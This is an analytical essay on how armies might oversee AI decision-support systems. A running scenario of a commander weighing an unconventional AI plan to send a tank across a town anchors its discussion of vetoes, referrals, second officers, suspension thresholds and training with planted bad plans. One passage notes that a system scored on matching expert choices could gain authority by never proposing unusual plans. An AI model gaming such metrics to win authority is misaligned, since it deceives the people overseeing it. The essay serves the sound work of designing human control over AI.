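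More people should be able to refer a plan than to reject it, because a supply sergeant may be the only person who knows that the tank has a damaged track. Similarly, at many airlines either pilot, however junior, can call for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away), and the one flying must comply. A go-around usually takes a few minutes and some fuel, whereas a referral at the river could mean losing the bridge, so an army could allow one referral per plan and limit how long it lasts.

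European law gives civilians some of these powers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing systems the act classes as high-risk be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification. There is therefore little experience of how well they work.

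The Cove's draft procedures for army units include a similar rule, a "second pair of eyes". A second officer would have to agree to a strike if the likely harm to civilians passed a threshold, or if an ally's system had recommended it. Each unit would set the threshold, the second officer's rank and the longest delay he could cause. Two people can compare a face with a photograph more easily than judge an original plan. At the river, the commander should therefore ask the second officer to check a particular fact, such as whether the streets are wide enough.

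Hospitals have tested how hard it should be to overrule software. Prescribing systems warn doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. Doctors can dismiss some alerts with a click and others only by giving a reason, while a "hard stop" blocks the prescription. In a randomised trial, Strom and colleagues (2010) tried a nearly hard stop on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a certain antibiotic. Doctors gave up the prescription after 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

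Those alerts gave ordinary advice about a well-known danger, but making them hard to overrule still hurt patients whose doctors had good reasons to do so. There is less reason to make it hard for a commander to reject a strange battle plan, since nobody knows the plan's merits nearly as well.

Suspending a system is a bigger step than refusing one of its plans, because every unit that depends on the system loses it. CSET wants units to have a Responsible AI Officer, a role modelled on their existing safety programmes. The officer would spread knowledge about AI and report incidents to a higher authority. An army could also let this officer suspend the system on grounds set in advance, such as a run of wrong forecasts about things the staff can check.

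### When a superior insists

Suppose the commander refuses to send the tank, and her general, who has seen the same recommendation, orders her to send it. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and a plan can be bad without being unlawful, so she would normally have to comply.

A German federal civil servant who thinks an order may be unlawful must first raise her doubt with her immediate superior. If he insists and she still has doubts, she must take it to the next level up. If that superior confirms the order, she has to carry it out but is no longer personally responsible, unless the order violates human dignity or she can recognise it as an offence. She can ask for the confirmation in writing.

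An army could use the same exchange of obedience for responsibility when a commander doubts that a plan is wise. The general could order the tank into the town, but only after hearing the commander's reason, and he would have to give the order as his own rather than tell her to do what the system recommends. Hearing her out is also useful because he may know that another brigade depends on the bridge, while she may know that the crew hasn't slept for two days. If they can't talk because the enemy is jamming the radio, the decision should stay with her.

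This rule mainly determines who is accountable for the decision. It improves the decision itself only if generals listen, and some will have made up their minds before they call.

### Protecting the person who raises a doubt

On 28 December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two cockpit crew members mentioned the falling fuel level but never pressed him about it. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Accidents like this led airlines to adopt crew resource management, which trains junior crew to state concerns plainly and captains to invite and respond to them. Under a common rule, if the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges, the other pilot takes control.

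Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether it had made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an effect on them would be hard to detect.

A headquarters could easily copy the requirement to respond. If the captain of the Vincennes had been required to answer in words when an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, he might have asked why the officer thought so, though he had little time.

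People also need protection when their doubts turn out to be wrong. The more discerning commander in the earlier example doubted 12 bad plans and 32 good ones out of 100. Almost three in four of her doubts were mistaken, yet refusing the plans she doubted still improved the average result. If an army punished mistaken doubts, people would soon stop voicing useful ones too. American aviation has a similar need for people to report their own mistakes, and it protects those who do. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

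### What to record

The first of The Cove's draft procedures is a spoken exchange before a strike. The operator states the recommendation, the system's confidence in it, the model that produced it and where the data came from. The commander repeats each item before approving. A second procedure adds a flag if the data came from an ally or an unknown source, or if the model was recently updated. The flag doesn't stop the strike, but it requires fuller records and makes a later review more likely.

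Repeating the items would show that the commander had heard them, but she could easily come to do it without thinking. She also can't learn much from a confidence of 0.94 when the plan is unlike any the system has proposed before. At the river, it would be more useful for the operator to state the assumption the plan depends on most and the age of the pictures it relies on.

Another draft gives the legal officer five questions to ask, such as whether the target is lawful on evidence that doesn't come from the AI. In the draft's scenario he has thirty seconds, or six seconds to ask each question and get an answer. He could settle some questions earlier, for example by marking protected sites on the map before the battle. The last and most original question is what the commander would want to know if she had ten more seconds. Her staff could use her answer to decide what to find out before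 the next recommendation arrives.

An army that wants to learn from these decisions also needs to know what the commander would have done without the machine. Asking her to write this down first could make her cling to it, as seems to have happened with the veterinary radiologists. Her staff could instead draw up the conventional plan before anyone opens the software's proposal. The record would then contain the staff's plan, the machine's plan, her choice and the reason for it, and the outcome.

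Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how often people override the system and how long approval takes. Both are easy to measure, but the override rate alone is not very informative. The discerning commander refuses 44 plans in 100 and averages 0.24 per plan. Someone who refused 44 plans in 100 at random would have the same override rate but average only 0.11.

### Reviewing the advice nobody took

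CSET recommends recording the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. The Cove's last draft procedure calls for a review after a strike that AI recommended, with the results going to the larger formation and eventually into doctrine. Both processes would probably miss a good plan that a commander turned down, because a rejected plan causes neither an accident nor a strike.

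People can review decisions to reject a machine's advice, as a study of medication alerts in outpatient clinics showed (Nanji and colleagues, 2014). Doctors had overridden about half of the alerts, and reviewers judged roughly half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. They could judge the overrides because the patient's notes usually showed whether the doctor had a good reason.

A brigade has limited evidence, but it can compare the software's assumptions with what its soldiers later find. It could review equal numbers of accepted and rejected plans, chosen at random so that staff don't pick the cases that make them look good. Reviewers should judge the commander's reason before they learn how the battle went, because a plan that failed can look foolish in hindsight.

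### Training with deliberately wrong advice

CSET also wants armed forces to train operators thoroughly, require those involved in lethal operations to pass an examination, and certify whole units regularly. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills. Both the training and the examination should mix bad plans with good ones.

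Airports similarly test the staff who watch baggage X-rays. Software inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags, and the screener learns straight after responding whether the threat was genuine. Planting a false plan in a wartime headquarters would be far riskier, because somebody might carry it out before anyone revealed that it was false, so armies should do this in exercises.

Some evidence suggests that such training helps. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only been told it could fail. But checking more did not completely remove the risk of following a false diagnosis. The participants could also look up the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, which often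 won't be possible with an unconventional plan.

One examination includes too few plans to grade an individual officer. Suppose an officer sees 20 good and 20 bad plans, all of them strange, and doubts 12 of the bad ones and 8 of the good. Someone who tossed a coin for every plan would have about a 13 per cent chance of doubting at least four more bad plans than good ones, so the result does not reliably show that the officer has the discernment that made a veto worthwhile earlier. An army would do better to pool many officers' results and use them to decide how much weight a commander's doubt should carry.

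### Granting and withdrawing authority

At US Army Cyber Command, military personnel watch AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) perform routine work, and a governance board decides, task by task, whether each agent may continue unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). The command gives each agent the same job description as a human and trains it for that job. In October its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said all work still had a human in the loop, and each team of agents reported to its human team daily.

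Granting authority by task is sensible, because a good record at sorting network data is little evidence that an agent can plan an attack. But agents work so fast that supervising them is difficult. Eubank said an agent had done in two days what took an analyst six months. If an analyst can check that work in a tenth of the time it takes to do it, the check takes about 18 days, during which the agent could do nine more jobs of the same size.

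The board can decide well only if it has a good measure of success. Braga and colleagues propose scoring recommendations by how closely they match the courses of action that experts would choose. This would count every unconventional plan as an error, so a system could gain more authority by never proposing one. Results from randomised exercises would be a fairer test.

An army also needs a rule for taking authority away from a system. For example, a system's unconventional plans might normally fail 20 per cent of the time, but fail half the time after the enemy changes his methods.

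| Suspend the system after | Chance of suspending it when 20% of plans fail | Chance of suspending it when 50% fail |
|---|---|---|
| **3 or more failures in 10 plans** | 32% | 95% |
| **5 or more failures in 10 plans** | 3% | 62% |

The stricter rule often suspends a good system, while the looser one often leaves a bad system in use. The stricter rule looks better at the river, where following the plans does harm once more than a quarter of them fail, provided that suspension means a few days of closer checking and not the end of the programme.

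A new model should not automatically be given the old one's authority. The Cove's article recommends that Australia specify when updating, retraining or replacing the model behind a decision-support system requires a new legal review. Any change that requires a review should also send the system back to its authorising body for new tests.

### Who will hold authority in the Autonomous Warfare Command

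The United States is setting up a headquarters that will have to make some of these choices. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". The phrase suggests powers to train people and buy equipment, as the Army and Navy do. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command.

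Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, are leading preparations for the command and report directly to Hegseth. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, says the Pentagon will nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and that the command should reach an initial level of operation by 1 October 2027. The command needs a new law, but if Congress doesn't pass one, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money is to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

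The mission in the memo is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Neither the announcement nor the memo, as Vincent describes them, establishes who may approve, overrule or suspend what a machine proposes. The Senate committee's draft offers a clue, because it would have the new command write doctrine and train forces but use them in operations through the other combatant commands. An officer fighting at the river would then still take her orders from the regional headquarters, while the new command would decide how she was trained to work with driverless vehicles.

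The draft would also give the command special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). This could get equipment to soldiers sooner, but it would also let an organisation whose purpose is to spread autonomous systems help judge whether they are ready. That is a good reason to keep the authorising body separate. Congress could still settle some of this, since the House version of the bill orders updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

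### The tank with two hours available

Suppose the enemy will finish digging in after two hours. The tank needs 12 minutes to cross the town and could leave as late as minute 108. But the infantry need 48 minutes on foot, even if nobody delays them, so they must leave by minute 72. The commander therefore has 72 minutes to decide. If the commander refuses the tank after that, the infantry will arrive too late.

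The operator reads out the recommendation and adds that it depends on the town being empty, but the latest pictures are three hours old. The commander says she thinks there are enemy infantry in the houses, and refers the plan. An intelligence officer confirms the two-hour deadline, and friendly infantry get orders to leave at minute 72 unless the commander has approved the tank.

A drone takes off while a patrol sets out on foot. A second officer, who hasn't heard the commander's opinion, checks whether a tank can get through the streets. She calls her superior, who confirms that the division still needs the bridge.

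If the patrol finds enemy infantry by minute 45, she refuses to send the tank, and the staff record that the software's assumption was wrong. If the patrol finds nobody and the streets are clear, her reason for doubting the plan no longer holds. She should usually send the tank, even if the plan still feels wrong, as long as the system's strange plans have done well in similar conditions.

By then she may have a different doubt, such as thinking that the enemy troops by the bridge won't run from a single tank. No patrol can check that, and she has already used her referral. She can still refuse for that reason and send the infantry, or her superior can hear her reason and order the tank forward in his own name.

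### The tank with two minutes available

Now suppose the enemy will finish in 14 minutes. The tank needs 12 minutes, which leaves two for the decision. The infantry would arrive 34 minutes too late, so refusing the tank probably means losing the bridge.

The operator takes fifteen seconds to give the recommendation, its main assumption and the age of the pictures. The commander then asks three questions that her staff prepared before the battle: whether the bridge still matters, whether the pictures are recent enough for the system's approved use, and whether the plan stays within the limit on vehicles she may risk. If any answer is no, she rejects the recommendation.

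If the answer to all three is yes, she still has her doubt and no time to investigate it. Her unit's exercises should already have shown how well such doubts distinguish bad plans from good ones. At the stakes used earlier, refusing a doubted plan is better than following it only if officers doubt bad plans at least a third more often than good ones. The threshold is higher here if losing the bridge would do more damage than was assumed earlier. If officers like her have not met it, she should follow the plan unless she knows a fact that the software doesn't have.

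She can also gain time by splitting the order. If the first kilometre of the route lies outside the town, the tank takes three minutes to reach the first houses. Sending it there at once gives her five minutes to decide instead of two, without delaying the attack. A drone already in the air could look at the nearest streets in that time. If she then says nothing, the tank stops at the edge of the town.

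### What the procedure costs

The two-hour version delays the tank by at least 45 minutes, during which the enemy keeps digging. The delay is worthwhile only if the check is likely to change the decision. If the drone had photographed every street ten minutes earlier, a patrol would add little information, and the commander should skip it.

Adding a second officer, a Responsible AI Officer and a record-keeper creates three extra posts. Filling them day and night in eight-hour shifts takes nine people. The corps that did its targeting with 20 people and Maven would then need 29, which is still far fewer than it needed before Maven.

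The checks can also become routine. Doctors often dismiss alerts because so many don't matter, and a commander who repeats four items before every drone movement will soon stop paying attention to them. The full procedure should apply only to high-stakes decisions, and somebody should regularly count how many referrals changed the outcome. A check that hasn't changed an outcome in a hundred cases may be worth dropping, unless it guards against a rare disaster.

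Adding people can also weaken authority. The second officer may assume that the commander has judged the whole plan, while the commander takes his signature to mean that he has judged it. It helps if he signs only for the question the commander asked, so that the record reads "streets wide enough for the tank" instead of "approved". A small headquarters that can't fill all the posts should give up the second officer first. It should keep the operator's warning about old pictures and the infantry's fixed departure time, which take almost no staff.
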